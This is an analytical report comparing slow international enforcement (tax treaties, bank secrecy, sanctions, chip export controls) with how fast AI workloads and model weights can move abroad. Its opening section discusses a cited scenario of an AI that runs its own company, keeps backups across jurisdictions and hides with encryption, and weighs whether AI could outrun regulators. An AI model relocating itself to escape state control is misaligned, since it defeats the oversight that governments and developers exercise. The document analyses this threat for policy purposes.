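# Slow International Enforcement and Fast-Moving AI Workloads

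## What is being compared, and why might speed matter?

A government can enforce its laws directly only on its own territory, so people and companies that dislike a law sometimes move the activity abroad. States respond by coordinating with one another, which is slow, while computing work can cross a border quickly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which coordinates tax policy among mostly wealthy states, began its project against corporate profit shifting in 2013, and the first countries applied the resulting minimum tax in 2024. In *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) shifted about a tenth of an AI model's traffic from Virginia to Illinois while the Virginia site cut its power over 15 minutes.

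The gap between those two numbers raises a worry about AI. Suppose a country puts strict limits on an AI system, and a company there is running a hundred thousand copies of it. The company moves the work to data centers in a second country. The first country negotiates with the second for years, and when they agree, the company moves the work to a third. Multinational firms have relocated this way for decades, but slowly enough that states eventually regained some control. If an AI could make the same move in an afternoon, states might never catch up.

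In this scenario, the party that moves is usually a company. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026) considers a leading American developer that wants to escape restrictive regulation or political pressure, and lists the chips, employees, money and intellectual property it would have to take along. In a more speculative version, the AI moves itself. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) describes an algorithm that controls its own company, keeps backups in several jurisdictions, manages its own locations and uses encryption to avoid detection.

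Some politicians have proposed moving a whole AI company. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to cut foreigners off from two of its systems. Knudsen (2026) reported in *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen* that by 1 July Austrian politicians were asking the EU to offer the company a "new home", but doubted that the offer was realistic.

### The basic terms

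Training an AI model produces a large file of learned numbers, called the *model weights*. Anyone with this file and suitable chips can run the model. These chips, called *accelerators*, are processors specialised for AI, usually graphics processors (GPUs). Running the model to produce output is called *inference*. Each running instance is a *copy*, and one set of weights can supply many copies. A *workload* is a computing job, such as training or running a model, together with the data and software it needs. A *haven* is a jurisdiction that will not enforce other states' rules on the activity in question.

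Inference is the easiest AI workload to move. *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (Luo and Yang, 2026) points out that training is episodic, while inference runs continuously and its requests travel over communication networks. The servers can therefore be far from the users, provided that the delay is tolerable, the remote site has spare capacity and the law allows it.

"Moving" is a slightly odd word for sending a model abroad, because the company sends a copy of the weights and still has them at home. If police seize the machines at home, they do not recover the copy in the other country.

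### Firms, offshore money and ships

Multinational firms serve as the precedent because they too can be spread across several countries. A firm registers in one country and may keep its factories, staff and customers in others. An AI service's owner, weights, accelerators and users can likewise be in different countries. Unlike AI systems, firms have exploited this separation for long enough to leave a record.

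The article *AI regulation* describes the contest between governments and companies as a three-step game. First, a government decides whether to regulate local conduct it considers harmful to its citizens. Companies then comply or try to escape the rules by exploiting differences between legal systems (regulatory arbitrage). Finally, the government tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. The game can end in no regulation, compliance, successful evasion or the company's exit. Speed matters because a company that can evade again before the government has finished responding in effect gets extra turns. Governments may also be unwilling to respond, and *Self-Driving Corporations*, an article about companies under algorithmic control, warns that competition between jurisdictions weakens lawmakers' ability to do so.

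*Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) offers the best-developed comparison with finance. Offshore finance is a worldwide network of firms that help clients avoid taxes and hide assets by spreading ownership over many jurisdictions. For example, a trust in Liechtenstein owns a company in Jersey, which controls companies in the Cayman Islands, which own a yacht and a Miami apartment for a Russian oligarch. Nussbaum then imagines an AI equivalent. A firm wants to sell machine-written misinformation to a party in a neighbouring country's election, but its home country forbids this. So a holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from an Irish firm. The training data come from a country with weak privacy law, the leased data center is in Brazil, and the profits go to a shell company in Guernsey.

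Nussbaum argues that money and AI both move at about the speed of electrons and are hard to find or seize across borders. Investigators need help from several governments, some of which profit from lax rules.

Shipowners register a disproportionate share of the world's large vessels in Panama and Liberia, under "flags of convenience", to avoid safety requirements, taxes, sanctions and labour standards. Nussbaum reasons that if owners can do this with massive objects that anyone can track, constraining the owners of software should be even harder. According to Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, four registries (Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Hong Kong) account for over half of maritime freight capacity, while the American share has fallen from 50% in the 1950s to 0.57%. The commentary welcomes the prospect of similar flags for AI and treats the American decline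 as a warning against licensing the technology.

The shipping example is weaker evidence about speed than it looks. The American registry took some seventy years to shrink, and a new flag changes only a ship's papers. The ship still has to enter ports, where local inspectors can board and detain it. The leased data center in Brazil is like a port for the Bermuda scheme, because Brazilian authorities could shut it down if they wanted to and knew what was running there. Offshore finance seems a better guide to whether they would know, since long chains of ownership make it hard to see who is doing what.

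Nussbaum expected governments to deputise large technology companies, much as they have made banks watch for money laundering, but said the effort "may not work very well". This was partly because Nussbaum thought models would get smaller and spread to owners with fewer scruples. In 2023 the most effective systems were expensive and belonged to big firms with a lot to lose.

### What "relocation" can mean

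Arguments about AI havens often conflate three acts that LoPucki distinguished: changing the legal home, moving the software, and moving the physical assets and operations, which for AI are mainly the machines.

Changing a company's legal home is mostly paperwork. Since 2022, a simple majority of shareholders has been enough to approve a move out of Delaware, according to Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice*, and Tesla and SpaceX have since left for Texas. Moves between countries are often easy too. Of the eight jurisdictions outside the United States that LoPucki surveyed, six gave companies at least one way both to enter and to leave their company law, and only China and Japan gave none. The company doesn't have to move anything physically, but its old home keeps its power over any assets that stay there and can seize them.

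Moving the software is more like downloading a file, and copies can be kept in many countries at once. Moving the machines means shipping accelerators abroad, or giving them up and finding others. A company could avoid this by renting machines abroad from an American cloud provider, but Redwood Research notes that the US government could still enforce its restrictions through the provider.

A finding about one of these acts does not apply to the others. LoPucki concluded that rules against algorithm-run companies could not be effective until substantially all jurisdictions had adopted them. That bleak conclusion concerns registration. LoPucki set aside the technical question of whether governments could find and destroy the algorithms themselves, assuming for the sake of argument that they would fail. That assumption matters a great deal for an AI that needs a building full of accelerators.

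### Taking the two speeds apart

Enforcement has two durations. *Installation time* is the time states take to agree on a rule, write it into law and make it work. *Execution time* is the time it takes to apply an installed rule to one case. The OECD's eleven years were installation time.

Installation time varies with who makes the rule. In UNU's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), an article for the United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala separates international frameworks, national law and industry standards, and observes that a safety protocol at a major laboratory can influence development sooner than a treaty that takes years to negotiate. Marwala's image for the resulting gaps is the merchant who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. (The merchant did need a second harbour.)

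A company can carry out a government order very quickly. The letter ordering Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June 2026 (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). It could not tell American users from others reliably enough, so it switched the models off worldwide. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

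The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models, but officials needed no new statute because export-control law already existed. The case is a limited measure of speed because Anthropic chose to cooperate and did not go to court. A company determined to leave would have behaved differently.

*Relocation time* is the time from the decision to move a workload until it is running at the new site. It includes finding capacity, copying the files and starting the model. Copying the files is the only step that resembles an ordinary file transfer.

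Starting a copy of a model means loading its weights into the accelerators' memory and getting it ready to answer. *Spatial LLM Workload Shifting Needs Foresight* (Du, Jia and colleagues, 2026) simulated an operator with three data centers that had to shift requests between them as power ran short. A plan that loaded copies in advance served every request. A plan that assumed loading took no time served only 67% when it was replayed with the real delays. The successful plan began rearranging copies about 90 minutes before a peak in demand, so the shift was not instant, though it was still much faster than any legislature can act.

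The new site also needs *spare capacity*, meaning suitable accelerators that have power and a network connection and are free to take new work now. In Luo and Yang's model of relocation, the work an operator sends to a site can never exceed the capacity available there, and a legal filter rules some sites out altogether. Where no spare capacity exists, somebody has to build it, and waiting for electricity can take up most of the time. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, and that companies should be willing to pay double the US price of power to open a year sooner.

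In the Virginia test, Williams and colleagues had two identical clusters of 80 Nvidia H100 accelerators, one in Ashburn and one in Chicago, with the same model already running on both. A benchmarking tool sent the requests. So the 15 minutes don't include time to copy weights to a new site or find a willing host, and the traffic never left the United States.

An invented example shows how much the choice of durations matters. Suppose a treaty takes eight years to negotiate, and officials can then enforce it with an order that takes effect in a day. A company needs ten minutes to copy its model's weights abroad and another twenty to start the model. If the foreign site has no free accelerators, the company also waits six months for them.

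| Durations compared | State | Company | Faster side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating the treaty against copying the file | 8 years | 10 minutes | Company, about 420,000 times |
| Enforcing the treaty against moving to a site with free accelerators | 1 day | 30 minutes | Company, 48 times |
| Enforcing the treaty against moving to a site without them | 1 day | 6 months | State, about 180 times |

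Every row involves the same state and the same company. Comparing the treaty with the file matches the slowest thing a state does with the quickest thing a company does, so it is little help in predicting whether the state could catch the company in practice.

Looking only at the bottom row would be just as misleading. A one-day order has no effect in a country that refuses to carry it out, and if the destination is a haven, the first government has to go back to negotiating. The eight years then matter, but they should be compared with the time the haven needs to gather enough accelerators and power for all hundred thousand copies, of which the ten-minute file transfer is a trivial part.

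The question is whether AI systems and the companies that run them could stay ahead of governments in a way that multinational firms could not, or whether their need for chips, power and buildings would slow them enough for institutions to keep up.

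## How long did states take to act together on tax and bank secrecy?

Governments have spent much of the past three decades building worldwide tax rules, which makes tax a good place to measure installation time. They ran separate efforts against people who hid money in foreign banks, which is usually illegal, and multinational firms that book their profits in low-tax countries, which is often legal. The effort against bank secrecy took 19 years, from the first joint report in 1998 to the first automatic exchanges of account data in 2017. The minimum tax on companies took 11 years, and two years later governments exempted American groups from its two main cross-border charges.

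Bank secrecy kept tax offices from learning what their residents earned on accounts abroad. A French bank reports its French customers' investment income to the tax office, so the customers can hardly hide it. Swiss banks used to report nothing, so France had to trust the customers to declare the income. Households held wealth equal to about a tenth of world GDP in tax havens. Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that before the 2010s the owners failed to declare around 90% of it properly.

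### Bank secrecy, 1998 to 2017

On 9 April 1998 the OECD's council approved a report on "harmful tax competition", with Luxembourg and Switzerland abstaining. Under the timetable in the OECD's *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (2000), member countries had until April 2003 to remove the harmful features of their tax regimes, though some existing beneficiaries could keep their advantages until the end of 2005. The OECD identified 47 possible havens outside its membership, asked each for information and held a long series of meetings with them. In June 2000 it named 35 tax havens and gave them a year to promise reform. It planned coordinated "defensive measures" against any that refused.

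The United States, the OECD's largest member, withdrew its support in May 2001, when the new Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, called the demands "too broad" in a newspaper article, according to The Nation's *'After Dirty Air, Dirty Money'*. In July, O'Neill argued in the *Statement of Paul H. O'Neill Before the Senate Committee On Governmental Affairs* that countries should not interfere in one another's tax policies and that tax competition makes governments more efficient. The timetable also drew a complaint about fairness, because the havens faced penalties from July 2001, while OECD members with similar practices faced none before April 2003.

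The OECD gave way, postponing the penalties and extending the havens' deadline by four months. It also stopped asking whether companies registered in the havens did any real business there. O'Neill said other members had wanted these changes too. The project now aimed only to get havens to answer specific questions about particular taxpayers.

That is of little use to a tax office that doesn't know whom to ask about. Johannesen and Zucman (2014) point out in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* that the United States made only 894 requests under its more than 80 tax treaties between 2006 and 2010. A single Swiss bank admitted in 2008 that it had more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

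Most havens refused to sign even these weak treaties until the financial crisis, when rich countries were running large deficits and wanted the revenue. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened economic sanctions against havens that had not concluded at least 12 treaties. Within five days every haven had promised to comply, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300. Almost a third of that year's treaties were with other havens, which counted toward the quota but didn't help any country that was losing tax. Johannesen and Zucman found that treaties usually took effect three to five quarters after signing. France and Switzerland, for example, amended their treaty in August 2009, and the change took effect in November 2010.

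### How FATCA turned foreign banks into reporters

The United States, having objected to the OECD's plan in 2001, later went further on its own. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) became law on 18 March 2010. It put pressure on foreign banks through the American firms that pay them, and it works roughly like this:

1. An American bank or company owes a payment to a foreign bank, such as interest or dividends on American investments.
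2. The payer checks whether the foreign bank has agreed to report its American customers to the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).
3. If the foreign bank has not agreed, the payer holds back 30% of the payment as tax.
4. To get the full amount, the foreign bank signs an agreement with the IRS or complies with an agreement that its own government has made with Washington.
5. The foreign bank then identifies its American customers and reports their accounts.

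The law itself imposes the duty on the payer, as the final IRS regulations (2013) explain. The Tax Adviser notes that a tax treaty can reduce the 30% rate. M&T Bank describes the two routes to compliance in the fourth step, and the second was necessary partly because some countries' secrecy laws barred banks from giving customer data to a foreign government.

Suppose a foreign bank receives $200 million a year from American investments and earns $5 million in fees from Americans who want secrecy. Refusing to report would cost it up to $60 million a year to protect $5 million. It could report the clients or get rid of them, and either would suit the IRS. Moving the bank's headquarters to another haven would change nothing, because the payer would still be in the United States. The only real escape would be to give up American investments, which few large banks could afford. (US sanctions exploit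 a similar dependence on American finance.)

FATCA was slow even though it could start without the havens' consent. The IRS published the final regulations in January 2013, almost three years after the law. It then changed the implementation dates, according to an editor's note in Tax Notes' *IRS Publishes Long-Awaited Final Regs on FATCA Implementation* (2013). In October, the IRS's *Notice 2013-69* (2013) gave guidance on the agreements that foreign banks had to sign. The IRS (2014) was still amending the regulations the next year, when the system began operating.

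Other governments wanted the same information about their own residents. According to *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018), the G20 asked the OECD for a global system in early 2013, and the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) on 21 July 2014. Banks in the first countries to adopt it started collecting data on 1 January 2016, and governments made the first exchanges in 2017.

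Under the CRS, a bank reports foreigners' accounts to its own country's tax authority, which sends the data to the owners' home countries once a year, whether or not anyone suspects the owners of wrongdoing. By 2025 the system included 125 tax administrations (Parrinello 2026, *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*). The United States is not among them and relies instead on FATCA, under which it had agreements covering 113 countries by 2022.

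### Company tax, 2013 to 2026

The OECD's project on "base erosion and profit shifting" (BEPS) started with a plan in 2013 and produced its main reports in 2015. Until 2015, and for some years afterwards, governments negotiated over how to define profits and which country they belonged to, but not over tax rates. In October 2021, 136 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15% for multinationals, as The Wire reported, and the first national rules to implement it took effect in 2024.

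A haven that refuses to apply the minimum tax leaves the money for other governments to collect. Suppose a group books $100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%. Ignoring deductions, the group owes another 10%, or $10 million, to reach the 15% minimum. The country where it booked the profit can collect this through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect it under the "income inclusion rule". If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can do so under the "undertaxed profits rule".

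On 5 January 2026 the 147 members of the OECD's tax forum weakened this arrangement, after what the OECD (2026) called "months of intense negotiations". They exempted groups with an American parent from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, in recognition of the United States' own minimum taxes. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) attributes the timing to the end of a temporary protection from the undertaxed profits rule, which had expired at the end of 2025. The United States wanted no gap, and the exemption covers financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026.

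American groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes, and the exemption doesn't change what they owe for 2024 and 2025, according to EY's *OECD releases Side-by-Side Package on Pillar Two Global Minimum Tax* (2026). Countries with the minimum tax have committed to write the exemption into their own systems, and the forum plans to review the effects by 2029. In the example above, an American group would still pay the $10 million if the haven had a domestic top-up tax. If it had none, other countries could no longer collect the money through the two cross-border charges.

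This exception is large because American multinationals account for about 40% of global profit shifting, Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate. At 15% and without loopholes, the tax would have raised about 9% of global corporate tax revenue, but Alstadsæter and colleagues calculated in 2023 that exceptions had already cut this to less than 5%. Their calculation left out American groups' domestic profits, and the 2026 package also shields those groups' foreign profits from the two charges.

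Multinationals shifted about $1 trillion to havens in 2022, or 35% of the profits they booked outside their home countries. The share of tax revenue lost had barely changed since 2015. That is a poor result for the project's first decade, though profit shifting might have grown without it. The minimum tax had not yet started, so these figures don't measure its effect.

### Where the time went

| Step | Dates | Time | Main work |
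|---|---|---|---|
| First OECD report to G20 threat | April 1998 to April 2009 | 11 years | Agreeing, and renegotiating after the US objection |
| G20 threat to more than 300 treaties | April to December 2009 | Under 9 months | Signing treaties |
| FATCA, law to operation | March 2010 to 2014 | About 4 years | Writing rules and building reporting systems |
| CRS, G20 request to published standard | Early 2013 to July 2014 | About 1½ years | Agreeing |
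| CRS, published standard to data collection | July 2014 to January 2016 | 17 months | Legislating and building reporting systems |
| CRS, data collection to first exchanges | January 2016 to 2017 | 1 to 2 years | Gathering and sending data |
| BEPS, plan to reports | 2013 to 2015 | About 2 years | Agreeing |
| BEPS, reports to minimum-tax deal | 2015 to October 2021 | About 6 years | Agreeing |
| Minimum tax, deal to first national rules | October 2021 to 2024 | Just over 2 years | Legislating |
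| Minimum tax, first national rules to US exemption | 2024 to January 2026 | About 2 years | Renegotiating |

The time states took to agree varied widely. Havens that had refused treaties for a decade gave in within five days once the G20 threatened them, so it took most of the previous eleven years to get powerful countries to make a serious threat. The time needed to pass laws and build systems varied much less. FATCA took about four years from law to operation, the CRS about three from published text to first exchange, and the minimum tax just over two from deal to first national rules. Three cases aren't many, but they suggest that governments need at least two years to put a rule of this kind into effect, even after settling the main points.

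The figure of 19 years also depends on the starting date. It took eight years from the G20's threat, and four from its request for a global standard. Four years is probably the better guide to how quickly states can act when the large economies want the same thing, because the 19 years include a period when they didn't.

### Where the money went

Bank deposits can cross a border in a day, so their owners had plenty of time to respond. In one secretly taped conversation, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people discussed what to do with $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts after the French-Swiss deal. The manager suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had promised to share information with France. (The tapes became public and the money went back to France.)

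Johannesen and Zucman tested whether others did the same. The Bank for International Settlements, which gathers banking statistics from around the world, gave them confidential quarterly data on 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011. The data showed, for example, how much French residents held in Swiss banks. The researchers matched these figures with 1,025 treaties and changes in law that allowed havens to share information. Their basic equation was:

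log(deposits) = α + β × signed + pair effect + quarter effect + error

"Signed" equals 1 once a country and a haven have a treaty, and 0 before. The pair effect controls for permanent features of each pair, such as the distance between France and Switzerland or a language they share. The quarter effect controls for shocks that hit everyone, such as the financial crisis. In the main estimate, β was −0.1156. Because the equation uses logarithms, this is a fall of about 11% (exp(−0.1156) − 1).

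Some of these deposits belonged to companies that the treaties did not affect. If tax evaders owned half the money, as the researchers assumed, the evaders' deposits fell by roughly 22%. Evaders apparently left most of their money where it was.

Depositors who moved their money mostly sent it to other havens. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Each extra treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven it had no treaty with, while havens it did have a treaty with gained nothing. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. Johannesen and Zucman also ran their test on deposits between banks, which are unrelated to personal tax evasion, and found no effect. This makes it unlikely that the cooperative havens were losing business in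 general.

The owners were not in much of a hurry. Deposits did not fall in the quarter when governments signed a treaty. They were about 12% lower two quarters later and 16% lower after three, which still left many people time to move before the treaty took effect. The speed of a bank transfer mattered less than having somewhere else to go. A complete network between 52 havens and some 220 countries and territories would have taken about 11,000 treaties, and the G20 had asked for 12 per haven. (An AI company would also need an open haven, but with machines waiting there.)

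The CRS closed many of these gaps at once. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) found in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* that it reduced deposits in havens by 11.5%. They compared foreign deposits in havens with those in ordinary countries, before and after each place put the standard into law, using data from late 2014 to September 2017. The havens in an earlier working version of the paper were Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Hong Kong and Macau.

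Depositors could still move their money to the United States. Deposits in the havens fell by about $45 billion, while foreigners' deposits in the United States rose by about $55 billion, according to NHH's *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (2021). The data do not show that the same money moved from one to the other, or that the new American deposits were used to evade tax. They also end in the year of the first information exchanges, so they mostly capture people preparing for the new system.

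Alstadsæter and colleagues at the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute, used Danish records to estimate how much evasion remained. Researchers in Denmark had compared reports from foreign banks with Danes' own bank transfers. If someone sends money to their account abroad in two consecutive years, the account must have existed on the 31 December in between, and the foreign bank should have reported it. In about 30% of cases, no report had arrived.

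The Observatory applied that 30% to the whole world and made three guesses about how much tax people evade:

| Scenario | Assumption | Offshore wealth untaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Half of unreported wealth evades tax | 0.30 × 0.50 = 15% |
| Central | 90% of unreported wealth evades tax, as before the CRS | 0.30 × 0.90 = 27% |
| High | All unreported wealth and 10% of reported wealth evade tax | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 37% |

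The Observatory's widely quoted fall "by a factor of about three" is the drop from about 90% to 27%. Even the high scenario would be a big improvement. But the worldwide figure extrapolates far from Danish evidence, and Denmark's tax office has unusually good records to check foreign reports against. The evidence for Denmark is stronger. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* that automatic exchange closed about 70% of the gap between the tax due on offshore wealth and the tax paid, mostly because people brought money home.

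### What still escapes

Newer studies mostly confirm that automatic exchange works, but show that its effects are uneven. Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues found in *Global Financial Transparency and Offshore Wealth Accumulation* (2026) that people in Norway who become wealthy are now much less likely to move money to offshore banks. They also did not find more use of complicated ownership structures, where one would expect determined evaders to go.

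South Africa's results are weaker. Taxpayers there doubled the foreign financial income they declared, from about $200 million a year to $400 million, around the time of the first exchanges, but foreign banks were reporting about $800 million (Johannesen, Riedel and Larsen, 2026, *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?*). The tax office had the evidence but apparently did not check it systematically. Hiding foreign income raised a person's chance of an audit correction by only about one percentage point, from around 10%. No low-income country takes part in the exchanges.

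Elsewhere the reports themselves are incomplete. Boas, Collin and colleagues (2026), in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?*, compared CRS data with estimates of offshore wealth. In the countries with the most detailed data, the reports covered between 38% and 93% of that wealth, although data quality had improved a lot. According to Parrinello, havens report about 40% less wealth than they are estimated to hold.

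Companies hide much of the difference. In a sample of 16 countries, companies held 3% of the reported accounts but 48% of the wealth. Tax offices that shared their figures could match 82% to 96% of individuals' accounts to a taxpayer. Denmark and Britain could identify the true owner only 60% of the time for companies that merely hold investments.

Some of these gaps come from the rules. Leaked records from an Isle of Man bank show that the bank had no duty to report 81% of the wealth it held for residents of participating countries. The duty passed to funds, trust companies and wealth managers, some of which the clients controlled, so those clients were in effect reporting on themselves. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, also found that clients at greater risk of exposure closed their accounts before reporting began. Customers can also hide money by emptying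 an account before 31 December, because banks report the balance on that date.

Havens also decide how strictly to police their own banks, and strict policing brings them no tax revenue. Research that Parrinello cites found that strong enforcement raised the amount of money returning home by up to 73%, while weak enforcement produced no response. Whistleblowers revealed that Credit Suisse, even under American supervision, kept more than $300 million of American clients' money secret after promising US prosecutors in 2014 that it would disclose such accounts.

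The CRS left out some assets, including property and crypto-assets. Around $45 billion, about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, went into British property. By January 2026, 76 countries had committed to exchange data on crypto-assets and 26 to exchange data on property. They expect the first exchanges in 2028, fourteen years after the OECD published the CRS, if they pass the necessary laws in time.

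## How quickly do sanctions and chip export controls take hold?

Sanctions can take effect much faster than the tax agreements did. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Two days later the European Commission, the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy announced that they would stop Russia's central bank from using its reserves abroad. By 28 February the American and EU measures were law. They froze about $300 billion, roughly half of the bank's reserves.

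Governments could use existing legal powers. The US Treasury used a 1977 statute on economic emergencies and an executive order on Russia from April 2021. The EU amended a sanctions regulation it had adopted in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. The amendment needed the agreement of every member government but no parliamentary vote. American officials had been warning of an invasion for months, which also gave the allies time to prepare.

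Russia's foreign reserves were easy to freeze because a central bank's foreign reserves are mostly entries in the books of other central banks, commercial banks and securities depositories. Euroclear, a depository in Brussels, held well over half of the frozen assets. A few such institutions only had to stop following Moscow's instructions, and nobody had to find or seize anything.

Russia had prepared too. After 2014 it cut its dollar holdings and bought more euros, gold and Chinese yuan. The euros would have given it some protection if the United States had acted alone, but the countries that issue the euro, the pound and the yen joined the sanctions. The sanctioning countries could not reach the yuan or the gold, which was in Russia.

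Cutting Russian banks off from SWIFT, the Belgian company whose network carries payment instructions between banks worldwide, took a little longer. On 2 March the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks effective 12 March, 16 days after the invasion. Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, stayed connected until June, largely because European countries were still paying for Russian energy through it. SWIFT could have disconnected Sberbank in March if the allies had been ready to accept the disruption.

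### Russian oil finds other ships

The allies also tried to use shipping and insurance companies as intermediaries. From 5 December 2022, they barred their own companies from carrying or insuring Russian crude oil sold for more than $60 a barrel. European insurers covered most of the world's tankers, so the allies seemed to be in a strong position.

Traders responded by buying old tankers, insuring them elsewhere and registering them under flags of convenience. In October 2023, ten months after the cap began, the United States first sanctioned tanker owners for breaching it. The United States sanctioned about 180 ships in one day in January 2025, and the EU had listed more than 550 by October 2025.

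A euro balance at Euroclear exists only in Euroclear's books, so Russia could not move it. Oil can leave on any ship that a buyer will let into port, and India and China were willing to buy. Assembling a fleet took money and time, but once it existed, the allies had to pursue it ship by ship.

### Chip controls since 2022

AI chips are physical goods like tankers, but much harder to replace. When the United States began to restrict them, one American company, Nvidia, designed most of the world's supply, and export law already allowed the Commerce Department to require licences by regulation. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on 7 October 2022, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records. The main changes since then have gone in both directions:

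| Date | US action | What Chinese companies could still do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences to export advanced chips to China | Buy slightly weaker chips, or buy through subsidiaries abroad |
| October 2023 | Tightens the technical limits and covers Chinese companies' purchases in other countries | Buy the H20, or rent chips abroad |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for the H20 | Rent chips abroad |
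| July 2025 | Lifts the H20 restriction | Buy the H20 until China restricted it, or rent chips abroad |
| January 2026 | Starts reviewing some exports case by case | Apply with a better chance of approval, or rent chips abroad |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for data centers that supply Chinese companies with a lot of computing power | Rent small amounts, or apply for a licence |

Within about a month of the first controls, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of an existing chip with slower connections to other chips. BIS took a year to tighten the limits. Nvidia then developed the H20 to meet the new ones, and BIS took another 18 months to require licences for it. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s. These imports were legal, but because of the controls the chips were weaker than Nvidia's best.

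Some of the delay came from governments changing their minds. After the United States lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the bureau's presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips going to China.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the most ambitious American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled exports of certain model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026, including the export category for model weights.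 US controls on the hardware have been tighter since then.

### How many chips did smugglers move?

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips reached China illegally through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips reaching buyers there.

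For the first estimate, it gathered indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which alleged that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing. It reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess was that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion. At that rate, 100 chips in genuine cases imply 400 smuggled chips. If investigators detected 80%, the same cases would imply only 125. The resulting median was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

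The second estimate started with the number of vendors in China. Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. It generally assumed that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, but allowed for larger sales while the H20 restriction was in force. It then added chips that buyers had imported without a vendor. The median estimate was 700,000.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by drawing thousands of random values for the uncertain inputs and averaging the results, with more weight on the first estimate. The combined median is still closer to the second because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging such distributions raises the median.

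Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the allegedly smuggled chips. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possible smuggling but allows that none may have gone to China. The estimate could change a lot if courts or journalists cleared up these two cases.

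A leak of 660,000 H100-equivalents is serious because it would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. At the top of the estimated range, smuggled chips would make up most of it. Smuggling also grew, from Epoch AI's central estimate of 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because smugglers had moved to newer, more powerful chips.

China's smuggled chips are few compared with the chips American companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centers, own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has the equivalent of around 5 million H100s. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world total, or about 8% if smuggled chips are included. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could provide the millions of chips needed to narrow this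 gap significantly.

Smuggling was also slow compared with copying a file. The 2025 estimate works out to about 1,300 H100-equivalents a day for the whole trade. A company that wanted 100,000 would have had to buy everything smuggled in over eleven weeks, then bring it all to one site with enough power.

### Renting instead of importing

Chinese companies had an easier option, which Epoch AI's estimate leaves out. A Malaysian company could buy Nvidia servers, install them in Malaysia and rent them over the internet to a developer in Beijing. Checking the chips' location would have revealed nothing wrong, because they were where they were supposed to be.

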